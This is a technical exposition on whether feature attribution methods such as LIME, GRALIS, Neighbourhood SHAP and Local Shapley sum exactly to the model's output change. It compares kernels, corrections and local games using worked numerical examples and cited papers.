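The two-feature result is a special case of a theorem by Weber. Suppose each feature i has its own probabilities pᵢ(S) for the coalitions S it might join, and its attribution is its expected marginal contribution. Weber calls such a rule a probabilistic value in *Probabilistic values for games* (1988). Gevaert and Saeys report that Weber proved that a probabilistic value is complete if and only if it is a random-order value.

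One direction is the telescoping argument above. For the other, collect the coefficients of each output again. Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, show that a linear rule is complete exactly when these coefficients, added over all features, are −1 for v(∅), +1 for v(N) and 0 for everything in between. For a probabilistic value, the zeros mean that

sum over i in T of pᵢ(T \ {i}) = sum over j outside T of pⱼ(T)

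for every coalition T other than the empty and full ones. *Efficiency Axioms for simplicial complexes* (2020) writes out this condition in a more general form, which also covers games where some coalitions can't form.

The equation describes a flow in which one unit of weight leaves the empty set, passes through the coalitions without loss, and reaches N. We can turn this flow into random orders by starting at the empty set and, at each coalition T, choosing the next feature j with probability proportional to pⱼ(T). Because the weight arriving at each coalition equals the weight leaving it, this procedure reaches T and then adds j with probability pⱼ(T). Each feature's attribution is therefore its average credit over these orders.

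Clark and Montgomery-Smith reach a similar result without assuming probabilities. They require only that the rule is linear and complete, and that in any game where no feature lowers the output, each attribution lies between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contribution. They show that every such rule is a mixture of single orders.

Every order contains exactly one step from s to s + 1 features, so in a complete average the steps from each coalition size must have a total weight of exactly 1, whether they start at the baseline or just short of the input. The kernel in the example gives them totals of 0.13, 0.35, 0.95 and 2.58, from the smallest coalitions to the largest. An analyst who wants a complete average can still choose which coalitions of a given size count most, but can't shift weight from small coalitions to the larger ones nearer the input.

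This rules out ordinary proximity kernels for any number of features and any measure of distance. After division, the weight on feature i joining the empty set is π(∅)/(d · Zᵢ), where Zᵢ is a weighted average of the kernel over all coalitions without i. If the kernel is lower at the baseline than at every other mask, π(∅) is below each of these averages. Each of the d weights is then less than 1/d, so they add up to less than 1. If the kernel is highest at the baseline, they add up to more than 1.

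This argument doesn't cover kernels that rank the baseline in the middle, like Fanale's example with values of 1, 2 and 1/2. Fanale derives no condition like a² = bc for three or more features, and leaves open which kernels preserve the sum.

Weber's chapter also helps in judging whether the failure matters. It distinguishes dividing a group's earnings fairly, which naturally requires an exact sum, from helping one player assess what joining a game is worth. A kernel-weighted average can be sensible for each feature separately, since it estimates what that feature adds near the input, but the averages need not sum to any particular total.

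### GRALIS

Fanale's method, Gradient-Riesz Averaged Locally-Integrated Shapley, multiplies the Shapley weights by an exponential kernel and divides by each feature's total weight, as above. It also replaces the marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) with an integral of the model's gradient, in the style of integrated gradients. Fanale doesn't present it as complete, and traces its gap to several causes.

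The weight of a coalition S is exp(−D²/(2σ²)), where D is the distance between the original and baseline values of the features in S. An empty coalition has D = 0 and gets the greatest weight, so the kernel gives more weight to inputs near the baseline. Fanale acknowledges this and withdraws the guess that a very narrow kernel turns GRALIS into LIME and a very wide one turns it into KernelSHAP. As the kernel narrows, each feature's attribution approaches its effect when added alone to the baseline. In the running example, that is (2, 0, 0, 0), the opposite extreme from LIME's (12, 10, 6, 0).

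Reversing the direction of the kernel doesn't restore the correct sum. If each kept feature in the running example, rather than each masked one, reduces the weight by a factor of e, the attributions sum to 4.45 after division, even with ordinary marginal contributions.

The kernel can break symmetry because the distance D depends on how far each feature is from its baseline, so features that play the same role can get different attributions. Fanale's example is the model x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0). At the input (1, 2), each feature contributes nothing alone and the pair contributes 2, so the Shapley values are 1 and 1. With σ = 1, GRALIS gives 0.12 and 0.38. Feature 1 gets credit only when feature 2 is present, and the kernel gives that coalition little weight because feature 2 is far from its baseline.

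To measure what feature i adds to S, GRALIS moves i and all the features in S together from their baseline to their original values, and integrates the gradient with respect to i. Only part of the change along this path is due to i. For a product of t features, the gradient at a fraction α of the way is proportional to αᵗ⁻¹, whose integral from 0 to 1 is 1/t. The Shapley weights then divide by t again, so each feature gets 1/t² of the interaction and all t together get 1/t.

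This loss occurs even with a constant kernel. In Fanale's toy model with three features, pairwise interactions of 4, −1 and 2 reduce the sum from 11 to 8.5. If the running example's formula also holds for values between baseline and input, its attributions would be (3.67, 1.67, 0.67, 0), which sum to 6 instead of 12. Keeping the features in S at their original values and moving only i would remove the loss, but Fanale prefers the joint path because it captures the joint curvature of the features' effects.

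Fanale reports an average gap of about 0.40 ± 0.18 on 1,187 breast tissue images from the BreaKHis dataset, classified by a DenseNet-121 network. The gap is an absolute difference in the model's output, not a percentage. The runs used about 25 patches per image, 30 random orders with their reversals, 10 integration steps and σ = 0.75.

Numerical error from the sampled orders and the integration steps causes some of the gap and would shrink with more computation. The path and the kernel cause the rest, which more computation would not reduce. Fanale has not separated the three, so the 0.40 does not measure the effect of locality weighting alone. Repeating the runs with a constant kernel would be a first step toward separating them. If the kernel is constant and the plain difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) also replaces the integral, the sum would be exact with any number of sampled orders, because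 the differences in each order telescope.

Fanale also reports a deletion test, which removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's score falls. Of six methods, GRALIS came second on BreaKHis, first on a second breast-cancer dataset and last on a set of lymph-node images. Fanale suggests that GRALIS's patches, about 19 pixels wide, were too coarse for the lymph-node images, where the cell structures that matter measure 5 to 15 pixels, but hasn't tested this by varying the patch size. Integrated gradients, whose attributions do add up apart from numerical error, came first on BreaKHis and last on the second breast-cancer dataset.

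## Ways of forcing the exact sum and what each gives up

At σ = 1, LIME's coefficients for the running example sum to 17.47, but the output changes by only 12. An analyst can keep the proximity kernel and still force the sum to 12, either by constraining the fit or by adjusting the coefficients afterwards.

By Shapley's uniqueness theorem, any complete rule other than the Shapley value must violate symmetry, linearity or the null-feature condition. The corrections below keep symmetry and give up something else:

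| Correction at σ = 1 | Attributions | Sum | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.13, 6.13, 3.21, 0 | 17.47 | completeness |
| Fit with both ends fixed | 6.76, 4.76, 1.84, −1.37 | 12 | null feature |
| Subtract an equal share of the gap | 6.76, 4.76, 1.84, −1.37 | 12 | null feature |
| Multiply by one factor | 5.59, 4.21, 2.20, 0 | 12 | linearity |
| Share the gap among nonzero coefficients | 6.31, 4.31, 1.38, 0 | 12 | linearity |

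### Fixing both ends of the surrogate

The most direct method uses KernelSHAP's two constraints, b₀ = v(∅) and b₀ + Σbᵢ = v(N), and keeps LIME's kernel for all other masks. *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games* (Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo, 1998) studies such fits for weights that depend only on a mask's size. The solutions, called least square values, have a simple closed form.

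Let w(s) be the weight of a mask that keeps s features, and let aᵢ be the weighted sum of the outputs of all interior masks that keep feature i. The argument about moving credit between two features, used above for the Shapley kernel, works for any such weights. It involves only masks that keep exactly one of features i and j, and it gives

α · (bᵢ − bⱼ) = aᵢ − aⱼ, where α = sum over s from 1 to d − 1 of C(d−2, s−1) · w(s).

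Here α is the total weight of the masks that keep i and remove j. The attributions must average [v(N) − v(∅)]/d, so averaging the equation over all j gives

bᵢ = [v(N) − v(∅)]/d + (aᵢ − ā)/α,

where ā is the average of the aᵢ. As Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues, in *Individual weighted excess and least square values*, put it, each player gets an equal share of the total, corrected for how its contributions differ from those of the others.

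With σ = 1, each additional kept feature multiplies the weight by e, so the interior weights are in the ratio 1 : e : e². Then α = 1 + 2e + e² = 13.83, and the equal share is 12/4 = 3:

| Feature | aᵢ | aᵢ − ā | (aᵢ − ā)/α | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176.96 | 52.04 | 3.76 | 6.76 |
| 2 | 149.31 | 24.39 | 1.76 | 4.76 |
| 3 | 108.88 | −16.04 | −1.16 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 64.55 | −60.38 | −4.37 | −1.37 |

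The sum is exact, and the surrogate now matches the model at both ends but fits it somewhat less closely elsewhere. However, feature 4 gets an attribution of −1.37 even though the model doesn't use it.

The formula requires α to be positive, which any proximity kernel guarantees. Faigle and Grabisch point out that a unique solution does not exist for every choice of weights, contrary to what Ruiz and colleagues stated.

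### Why the null feature pays

Zhang and colleagues also report a theorem by Ruiz and colleagues that describes every complete, linear and symmetric rule. Let Dᵢ(s) be the average output of the masks of size s that keep feature i, minus the average output of those that remove it. Every such rule then has the form

bᵢ = (1/d) · [v(N) − v(∅) + sum over s from 1 to d − 1 of c(s) · Dᵢ(s)],

and the only freedom is in the constants c(s), one for each interior size. The Shapley value sets them all to 1. A fit with fixed ends has c(s) = (d − 1) · C(d−2, s−1) · w(s)/α. These constants average 1, but a proximity kernel makes them larger for large masks and smaller for small ones.

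For feature 4, they work out as follows:

| Features kept, s | D₄(s) | c(s), Shapley | c(s), σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.67 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 2 | −2.00 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 3 | −9.33 | 1 | 1.60 |

The differences are negative because a null feature takes a place in the mask that a useful feature could fill. Among masks that keep three features, the one without feature 4 keeps all the useful ones, while each of the others is missing one. With Shapley's constants, the differences add up to −12 and cancel the total of 12 exactly. With the proximity kernel, they add up to −17.47, which leaves −5.47, and a quarter of that is the −1.37.

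### Kernels and the values they produce

In *Alternative Methods to SHAP Derived from Properties of Kernels*, Hiraki, Ishihara and Shino (2024) derived the same closed form in LIME's setting and used it to match kernels with attribution rules. They also proposed two kernels that, unlike the Shapley kernel, give more weight to masks near the input. In the first, the weight is proportional to the number of features kept. In the second, it doubles with each additional feature kept, which corresponds to p = 2/3, or σ ≈ 1.20.

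Applied to the running example, the kernels in their note give these attributions:

| Weight on interior masks | Resulting rule | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| only masks that keep one feature | equal surplus | 4.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
| masks that keep one or remove one, equally | FESP | 6.25, 4.25, 2.25, −0.75 |
| all equal | least square prenucleolus | 5.88, 3.88, 1.88, 0.38 |
| proportional to size | proposed in the note | 6.31, 4.31, 1.81, −0.44 |
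| doubling with size | proposed in the note | 6.5, 4.5, 1.83, −0.83 |
| Shapley kernel | Shapley value | 6, 4, 2, 0 |

FESP stands for Fair-Efficient-Symmetric-Perturbation. The note's formula for it omits the equal share that makes the sum exact, so the row above comes from the kernel instead.

Equal surplus gives each feature what it adds alone and divides the rest evenly among all features, so here the null feature gets the same attribution as features 2 and 3. The method needs only d + 2 model outputs, which makes it attractive when there are many features, but in that case most of them may be irrelevant to a given prediction.

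The note leaves open which axioms the two proposed rules satisfy. But both rules are complete, linear and symmetric and differ from the Shapley value, so each must give some null features a nonzero attribution.

### Subtracting an equal share

An analyst can run LIME as usual and then subtract gap/d from every coefficient. In the example, that is 5.47/4 = 1.37, and the result is the same as fixing both ends.

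The condition α · (bᵢ − bⱼ) = aᵢ − aⱼ comes from masks that keep exactly one of the two features, so it does not involve the full or the empty mask. Credit can also move from j to i in LIME's ordinary fit, so that fit must satisfy the same condition. Both fits therefore have the same differences between attributions, so they can differ only by a constant added to every feature. Requiring the exact sum sets that constant to −gap/d.

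The proof covers coin-flip weights and any others that depend only on a mask's size, including the package's defaults. After the correction, the null feature gets −0.80 with the image defaults, −1.27 with the text defaults and 1.52 with the table defaults. The correction and the constrained fit agree exactly only when there is no penalty and the fit uses all masks (or unlimited copies). In a small sample, some features appear together more often than others, so the constrained fit no longer spreads the gap evenly.

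Game theorists reached a similar result for the Banzhaf value, which LIME's regression returns when the kernel width is unlimited. *The Least Square Nucleolus is a Normalized Banzhaf Value* (Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and Fiestras-Janeiro) gives the example of three players who must all be present to earn 1, and a fourth who contributes nothing. The Banzhaf values are 0.25 for each of the three and 0 for the fourth. They sum to 0.75, and splitting the missing 0.25 equally gives every player another 0.0625, including the fourth. The paper prints 0.1875 for the fourth player, but then the payments would sum to 1.125.

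*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Li and Yu that extends the connection to all semivalues. Every semivalue equals the solution of a weighted regression plus the same amount for every player. Subtracting an equal share therefore preserves the features' ranking but can change their signs.

The correction is standard in software that estimates Shapley values. *FastSHAP* (2021), which trains a neural network to output the estimates directly, uses it as a final layer. The FastSHAP paper proves that the correction can't move an estimate further from the true Shapley values in Euclidean distance, because it projects the estimate onto the plane of attributions with the correct sum, which contains the Shapley values. The paper's displayed formula has a sign error, but its algorithm is right. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value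 feature attributions* (2022) recommends the same step for estimators that average sampled marginal contributions.

The guarantee also applies to LIME's coefficients, whose distance from the Shapley values falls from 3.25 to 1.75 in the example. But the guarantee covers the attributions as a whole, and a single one can move further from its Shapley value, as feature 4's does. Being closer to the Shapley values is also an improvement only for someone who wants those values. In an estimator of Shapley values, the gap is an error that more sampling would usually shrink, whereas LIME's gap comes from interactions and would remain with unlimited copies.

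The equal share is least suitable when most features are irrelevant. Suppose the running example had 20 features and the model still used only three. With coin-flip weights, null features don't affect the gap, so it would still be 5.47 at σ = 1. Each feature's attribution would fall by 0.27, and the 17 null features would account for 4.65 of the correction, or 85%.

### Multiplying by one factor

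Multiplying every coefficient by [v(N) − v(∅)]/Σbᵢ also makes the sum exact. In the example, the factor is 12/17.47 = 0.687 and the attributions are (5.59, 4.21, 2.20, 0). These are closer to the Shapley values than the equal-share attributions are, and the null feature's attribution stays at zero.

The scaling factor depends on the model's outputs, so the rule is no longer linear. Suppose a second model has the output 12x₄. LIME explains it correctly with (0, 0, 0, 12), and the factor is 1. If an ensemble adds the two models, the factor for their sum is 24/29.47 = 0.814, and feature 4 gets 9.77. Feature 4 adds exactly 12 to every coalition it joins, but its attribution falls by 2.23 because of interactions among the other three features. Subtracting an equal share of the excess from each feature has the same defect and leaves feature 4 with 10.63. Both corrections can change the attribution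 of a feature that adds a fixed amount, although the proportional one leaves it unchanged if that amount is zero.

The more serious problem arises when positive and negative coefficients nearly cancel. Consider a variant of the sickness score that is 5 for fever alone, 4 for cough alone and 2 for both. LIME's coefficients are 5 − 7p and 4 − 7p, and the correct total is 2:

| p | σ | LIME's coefficients | Factor | After multiplying |
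|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1.32 | 0.52, −0.48 | 50 | 26, −24 |
| 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.45, −0.55 | −20 | −9, 11 |
| 0.731 | 1 | −0.12, −1.12 | −1.62 | 0.19, 1.81 |

A tiny change in the kernel width reverses both signs. At σ = 1 the numbers look reasonable, but the negative factor has reversed the ranking, so cough receives almost all of the attribution even though fever scores higher on its own. Subtracting an equal share gives the Shapley values, 1.5 and 0.5, at every width.

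*ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problems in proportional rules based on what each feature adds alone. In one of its examples, two features add 10 and −9 alone but raise the output by 15 together, so the rule multiplies each by 15 and assigns 150 and −135. A version that avoids reversing the ranking still deviated widely and erratically from exact Shapley values on house price predictions, because its denominator can still be close to zero.

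### Sparing the null features

ESENSC, the rule that Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues recommend instead, shares the remainder equally but only among features that appear to affect the prediction. For each feature, it starts from the average of what the feature adds alone and what the prediction loses when the feature is removed. In the running example, these averages are (7, 5, 3, 0), which sum to 15. Feature 4 has no effect in either test, so the rule subtracts 1 from each of the other three, and the result is (6, 4, 2, 0).

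The match with the Shapley values is partly luck, because the only interaction among more than two features involves all the features that share the remainder, and ESENSC divides such an interaction correctly. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues prove that the rule always agrees with the Shapley values when interactions involve at most two features. The rule needs only 2d + 2 outputs. In their experiments with neural networks and boosted trees, it stayed closer to the exact Shapley values than many sampling-based estimates did.

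The same idea works for LIME's coefficients, where dividing the gap of 5.47 among the three nonzero coefficients gives (6.31, 4.31, 1.38, 0). But a tiny change in the model can then change the attributions abruptly. If the model in the running example also included the term 0.001x₄, feature 4 would count as active under ESENSC and receive −0.749 instead of 0. With LIME, a null feature's coefficient is rarely exactly zero in a finite sample, so the analyst needs a threshold, and sampling noise can make a feature near that threshold gain or lose a full share of the gap.

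A zero coefficient doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. In the original sickness score, both coefficients are zero at p = 0.625, so rescaling them can't supply the missing 2, and there is no feature with a nonzero coefficient to assign it to.

Alonso-Meijide and colleagues analyse a rule that avoids thresholds by never reducing a player's payoff below what the player gets alone. For the exponential kernel in the running example, this also gives (6.31, 4.31, 1.38, 0). The rule doesn't help when the correction is positive, as in their four-player example, where the null player still gets 0.0625 instead of 0. It also fails when features overlap. In the original sickness score, fever and cough each score 5 alone, so attributions that total 2 can't give both at least 5.

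### Tuning the width until the sum fits

Another option is to choose the kernel width (σ = 2.12 in the running example) that makes the sum of the unadjusted coefficients exact.

The idea is tempting because there is no agreed criterion for choosing the kernel width. *s-LIME* (2022) shows that changing the width can drastically alter an explanation, and that for one wine in a test dataset, LIME's coefficients all vanished at σ = 0.1. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) and *Green LIME* (2025) both describe the choice as unsettled. *OptiLIME* (2020) aims to balance a close fit with coefficients that stay stable between repeated runs.

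Tuning for the sum answers a different question. For a single interaction among t features, the sum is exact when t · p^(t−1) = 1:

| Features in the interaction | p | σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | unlimited |
| 3 | 0.577 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 0.669 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.774 | 0.90 |

The tuned kernel width reflects how many features interact rather than the size of the region in which the model is roughly linear. If only pairs of features interact, an exact sum generally requires removing the kernel.

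The required width can also differ between predictions of the same model. Suppose that the running example's formula, 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ + 6x₁x₂x₃, holds for any values of the features, with a baseline of zero. Three inputs that differ only in x₃ then need different widths:

| x₃ | Change in output | Width that makes the sum exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.12 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 0.98 |
| −0.2 | 4.8 | none |

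For the last input, the sum is exact only at p = 0.435, which no proximity kernel on evenly drawn masks can reach. For the other two, the average masked copy keeps 56% and 74% of the features. These explanations would be averages over neighbourhoods of different sizes, so part of the difference between them would come from the tuning.

Tuning also gives up linearity, because the width now depends on the model's outputs. Nor does it fix the surrogate, which still misses the model's output at both ends in the running example.

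### Whether linearity is worth keeping

Several of these corrections sacrifice linearity, which Li, Liu and colleagues argue is a poor axiom to insist on. They score a ranking by adding the players in order, best first, and summing the outputs after each addition. A random search quickly found two four-player games in which ranking by Shapley value gives the highest possible score, but when the games are added together, the Shapley ranking gives the lowest. Adding two models' attributions can therefore produce a poor ranking for the combined model.

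This argument counts against linearity in general, but it doesn't show that any particular nonlinear correction is good. One established nonlinear rule is the egalitarian least core. Among attributions with the exact sum, it selects those that minimise the largest amount by which any coalition's output exceeds its members' combined attributions, and it breaks ties in favour of the smallest sum of squares. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that the rule treats interchangeable players equally and gives null players zero.

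In the running example, the least core gives (4, 4, 4, 0). Every coalition's members receive at least as much as the coalition produces, so the tie-break, which favours equal amounts, determines the result. Features 1, 2 and 3 get the same credit, although feature 1 adds 2 by itself and features 2 and 3 add nothing without it.

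## Putting locality into the comparison data instead of the weights

LIME's kernel and the corrections to it keep the game and its baseline fixed and change only the treatment of the model's outputs. An analyst can instead keep the Shapley weights and make the game itself local by replacing absent features with values from inputs near the one being explained.

Tabular LIME treats a masked copy as near the input if it keeps most of the input's features, however extreme the replacement values are. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the input (1, 1, 1). LIME gives the copy (1, 1, 10000) more weight than (1, 2, 2) because it changes one feature instead of two.

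### Neighbourhood SHAP

Their alternative, Neighbourhood SHAP, starts from a set of reference rows, usually training data. To compute v(S), it combines the input's values for the features in S with each reference's values for the rest, runs the model on each combination, and takes a weighted average of the outputs. Each reference's weight is proportional to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the input. KernelSHAP with the same references weights them all equally, which is the limit as σ becomes very large. Changing σ changes only the weights, so it requires no new model runs.

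The Shapley axioms still hold because they concern how to divide a game's payoff, whatever the game is. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that the Shapley values for a distribution of references are the average of the Shapley values for each reference alone. With a single reference r, the attributions sum to f(x) − f(r), where f is the model. A weighted average of these attributions over references therefore sums exactly to f(x) minus the weighted average of f(r). All the steps of a reference's game share one weight, whereas a kernel on marginal contributions gives different weights to the steps within an order.

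This argument holds only if each reference keeps the same weight in every coalition. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues use such weights in one formula of their supplement, but their main definition measures D over the absent features only, so the weights change with S. The sum stays exact either way, but with changing weights a feature that the model ignores can get credit. For the model f = x₁ at the input (0, 0), with references (1, 0) and (−1, 1) and σ = 1, distances over whole rows give the attributions (−0.46, 0). Distances over absent features give (−0.23, −0.23), so the unused feature gets half the total. This violates no axiom, because the changing weights mean that feature 2 is no longer a null player.

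### What the sum now equals

Consider the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 2), where the output is 4. Moving a single reference towards the input gives:

| Reference | Attributions | Total | Interaction coefficient | Leave-one-out total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (1.8, 1.8) | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| (1.98, 1.98) | 0.0398, 0.0398 | 0.0796 | 0.0004 | 0.08 |

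The attributions always sum exactly to the prediction minus the output at the reference, and this difference shrinks to zero as the reference approaches the input. With many references, the sum is the prediction minus the local average prediction. In a finite dataset, a very narrow kernel puts almost all the weight on the nearest reference, so the sum approaches f(x) minus the output at that reference. This difference need not be zero.

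As the reference moves toward the input, the interaction shrinks faster than the total. Leave-one-out attributions, which LIME approaches as its kernel narrows, overstate the total by 100% when the reference is (0, 0) but by only 5% when it is (1.8, 1.8). If the model is smooth and has a nonzero slope at the input, a reference close enough to the input leaves the game with almost no interactions, so the choice of weights hardly matters. This isn't guaranteed for tree ensembles, because their outputs can change abruptly near the input.

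Attributions from references on opposite sides of the input can also cancel. With equal weight on (1.8, 1.8) and (2.2, 2.2), the attributions for the product are (−0.02, −0.02), although the output changes by about 2 per unit change in either feature. A feature with a small attribution can therefore still be locally important. Merrick and Taly found a similar effect with ordinary background data. In a model of bike rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals but the largest attribution in over 60% of the single-reference comparisons. They recommend checking the spread of the attributions before reporting their average.

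### What the experiments found

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that outputs 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. With x₂ fixed at 2, SHAP and LIME give feature 1 the same attribution at every positive x₁. Neighbourhood SHAP gives it a smaller attribution the further x₁ is from the jump at zero.

On real data, narrowing the neighbourhood sometimes reversed the sign of an attribution:

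- For a bike-rental record with a normalised temperature of 0.82 (the median is 0.50), ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution and Neighbourhood SHAP a negative one. Temperature and rentals have a correlation of +0.47 overall, but −0.08 among records within 0.05 of that temperature.
- For a Boston district where 18.76% of residents had low socioeconomic status, this share had a negative attribution under ordinary SHAP and a positive one in a narrow neighbourhood. Its correlation with house prices is −0.76 overall and +0.15 among similar districts.

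Both local correlations are weak. They show that the global trend disappears near these inputs, but are much weaker evidence that it reverses.

Another test measured how well the attributions predict the model's output on perturbed inputs. On the bike, Boston and iris datasets, narrower neighbourhoods gave significantly lower errors close to the test input. The advantage was smaller with more features, which Ghalebikesabi and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of measuring distance in many dimensions.

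They also tested an adversarial model that predicts reoffending from race alone on realistic inputs, but switches to an irrelevant column when an input looks like an artificial mixture. The switch can hide the model's bias from explanation methods that rely on such mixtures. On average over ten people, Neighbourhood SHAP with σ = 0.5 attributed nothing to the irrelevant column and a larger share to race than KernelSHAP did. Mixtures of nearby inputs look more like real data, so the model switches less often.

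One deletion test involved replacing each record's top 20% of features with average values, retraining the model and measuring the change in its test score. The change was larger for Neighbourhood SHAP than for ordinary SHAP in all six comparisons, from 0.259 against 0.232 on the bike data to 0.271 against 0.098 on the census income data.

Narrow neighbourhoods make the estimates noisier because a few references get most of the weight. For the hour feature in one bike model, the standard error was about 582 at narrow widths, compared with 128 for ordinary SHAP.

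The change in scale also makes the methods awkward to compare. In one simulated example with an output of about 1, the SHAP values sum to 1.00 and the Neighbourhood SHAP values to 0.22. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore divide each set of attributions by its standard deviation for most of their comparisons. The rescaled attributions no longer sum to a difference between model outputs, so those comparisons do not use the exact sum.

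### The objection that the question has changed

Attributions that total 0.76 do little to explain why the model gives 4 for the input (2, 2) and 0 for the baseline. They add up exactly only because the total they have to match has changed. In the limit, the method compares the prediction with the prediction for an almost identical input, so there is no difference left to explain.

A case study by Merrick and Taly supports this objection. They explained an income model's prediction for one person against many references, then grouped the references by the attributions they produced. The largest group, 55.3% of the references, consisted of people similar to that person. In this group, no feature had an attribution above 0.02 in magnitude, and Merrick and Taly call these references irrelevant.

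Every additive method depends on a reference point, whether or not it states one, as Sarpong and Commey note. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites Miller's finding from the social sciences that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. Merrick and Taly conclude that the person who wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately. For example, they would explain why a student's work got a B+ by comparing it with work that got an A−, not with all submissions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the background data as part of the definition of what SHAP estimates, and *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends always reporting the baseline with the attributions.

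The reply refutes the idea that the global average is the natural comparison, but it doesn't show that nearness alone makes a comparison useful. The A− submissions are useful because they are close in quality to the B+ submission and also received a different grade, and the student wants that difference explained.

Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, choose references that meet both conditions. For a rejected loan applicant, they use the 100 nearest people whom the model would accept. Every reference scores at or below the rejection threshold, so the total is at least the applicant's score minus the threshold and can't be zero.

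Albini and colleagues tested the method on two credit datasets and one on wine quality, simulating users who change their top-ranked features until the decision flips. On all three datasets, their attributions led to smaller changes more often than SHAP with ordinary background data did. But they took the direction in which to change each feature from the nearby references for their own method and from overall correlations for the others, so part of the advantage may come from the directions rather than the attributions.

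By linearity, the ordinary, global Shapley values equal the local Neighbourhood SHAP values plus a remainder, which Ghalebikesabi and colleagues call Anti-Neighbourhood SHAP. In the product example, each feature's attribution of 2 splits into 0.38 for the difference between the input and its neighbour, and 1.62 for the difference between the neighbour and the distant baseline. Across both features, these parts total 0.76 and 3.24, which sum to the original 4.

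### Restricting the players

Other methods keep the baseline and limit which players take part. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for data valuation, where the players are training examples and v(S) is how well a model trained on S performs on one test case. It computes Shapley values only among the examples that the model's structure links to the test case, such as its nearest neighbours, and gives all others zero.

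The values sum exactly to the performance gained from this support set. This sum differs from the full total by the amount the excluded examples would have changed performance. It is also exact for the full game only when those examples have no influence, as in nearest-neighbour models with a fixed distance threshold.

Yang and colleagues also bound the error in each value. Suppose each excluded example can change an included example's marginal contribution by at most some amount, and their combined effect is at most the sum of their separate effects. The included example's value is then wrong by at most half the sum of those amounts, because each excluded example comes before it in only half of all orders. In the running example, if only features 1 and 2 play, feature 1 gets 4 instead of 6. Feature 3 can change feature 1's marginal contribution by up to 6, so the error bound is 3.

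Across four types of model, the local values correlated with estimated global values at 0.516 to 0.839. For a nearest-neighbour classifier of handwritten digits, increasing the support set from 1 example to 20 raised the correlation from 0.443 to 0.901. But training on the 10% of the data ranked highest by local value gave an accuracy of 68% to 72% at every support size, compared with 60% for the global ranking, so the local ranking's usefulness evidently did not depend on how closely it agreed with the global values. The global values were estimated by sampling, so noise may partly explain the global ranking's lower accuracy.

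### Sliding windows

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) attributes a language model's output to parts of its prompt. One variant saves model calls by sliding a window along the prompt, computing Shapley values among the features inside it, and averaging each feature's values over the windows that contain it. With ten features and a window of three, this takes at most 64 coalition evaluations instead of 1,024. A window of one gives leave-one-out attributions, and a window as long as the prompt gives the ordinary Shapley values.

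They use a game of four features, a to d, to prove that the result need not be complete. The output is 1 for {a, b} and for {b, c}, 2 for all four features, and 0 otherwise. Windows of two give attributions of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, which sum to 5/4 instead of 2. Symmetry also fails, since a and c play identical roles in the game but get different attributions because a appears in one window and c in two.

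The proof treats features outside the window as absent, but the published algorithm keeps them present. Running the algorithm as written on the same game gives 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2, which sum to 13/4. The conclusion holds in both versions, but the sum is too low in the proof's version and too high in the algorithm's.

### Fixing the context

*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (Ma, Yang and Townsend, 2026) explains models of images with several colour or infrared channels. For each position, the method computes Shapley values among the channels there and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. These Shapley values sum exactly to the drop in output when the baseline replaces all the channels at that position.

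Ma and colleagues prove that no attribution rule can, in every game, both match this drop at every position and sum to the full change in output. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 1 only when two positions are both present. The drops count this interaction twice and sum to 2, as leave-one-out attributions do.

Averaging over contexts avoids this conflict. The Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players in groups, adds whole positions in random order, so a position's channels are sometimes added to an empty image and sometimes to a nearly complete one. The attributions sum to the full change in the model's output, but those for a position's channels no longer sum to the drop from removing that position.

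On satellite images of burn scars, Ma and colleagues compared their method with a sampled Owen value. Their method did better on every measure they reported, with at most 4,480 model evaluations per image instead of 76,800. Some of these measures favour their method by design. The deletion test, for instance, starts from the full image, which is the context the method assumes. But the method also did better in the test that adds positions to an empty image. They acknowledge that sampling noise in the Owen estimates may account for part of the difference.

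### One game or several

Applied to the running example, the restrictions give the following results. The second row assumes that the formula 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ + 6x₁x₂x₃ also holds for values between 0 and 1:

| Game | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 12 |
| Absent features set to 0.9 instead of 0 | 1.122, 0.922, 0.542, 0 | 2.586 |
| Only features 1 and 2 play, others absent | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 6 |
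| Groups {1,2}, {3} and {4}, each with the rest present | 7, 5, 6, 0 | 18 |
| Same groups, averaged over contexts (Owen value) | 5.5, 3.5, 3, 0 | 12 |
| Windows of two, with the rest present | 7, 6, 4.5, 0 | 17.5 |

All these methods use ordinary Shapley weights, and the attributions sum exactly within each game. Neighbourhood SHAP and Local Shapley use one game per explanation. Their totals differ from the original total by an amount that an analyst can compute and report, such as the gap between the local and global average predictions.

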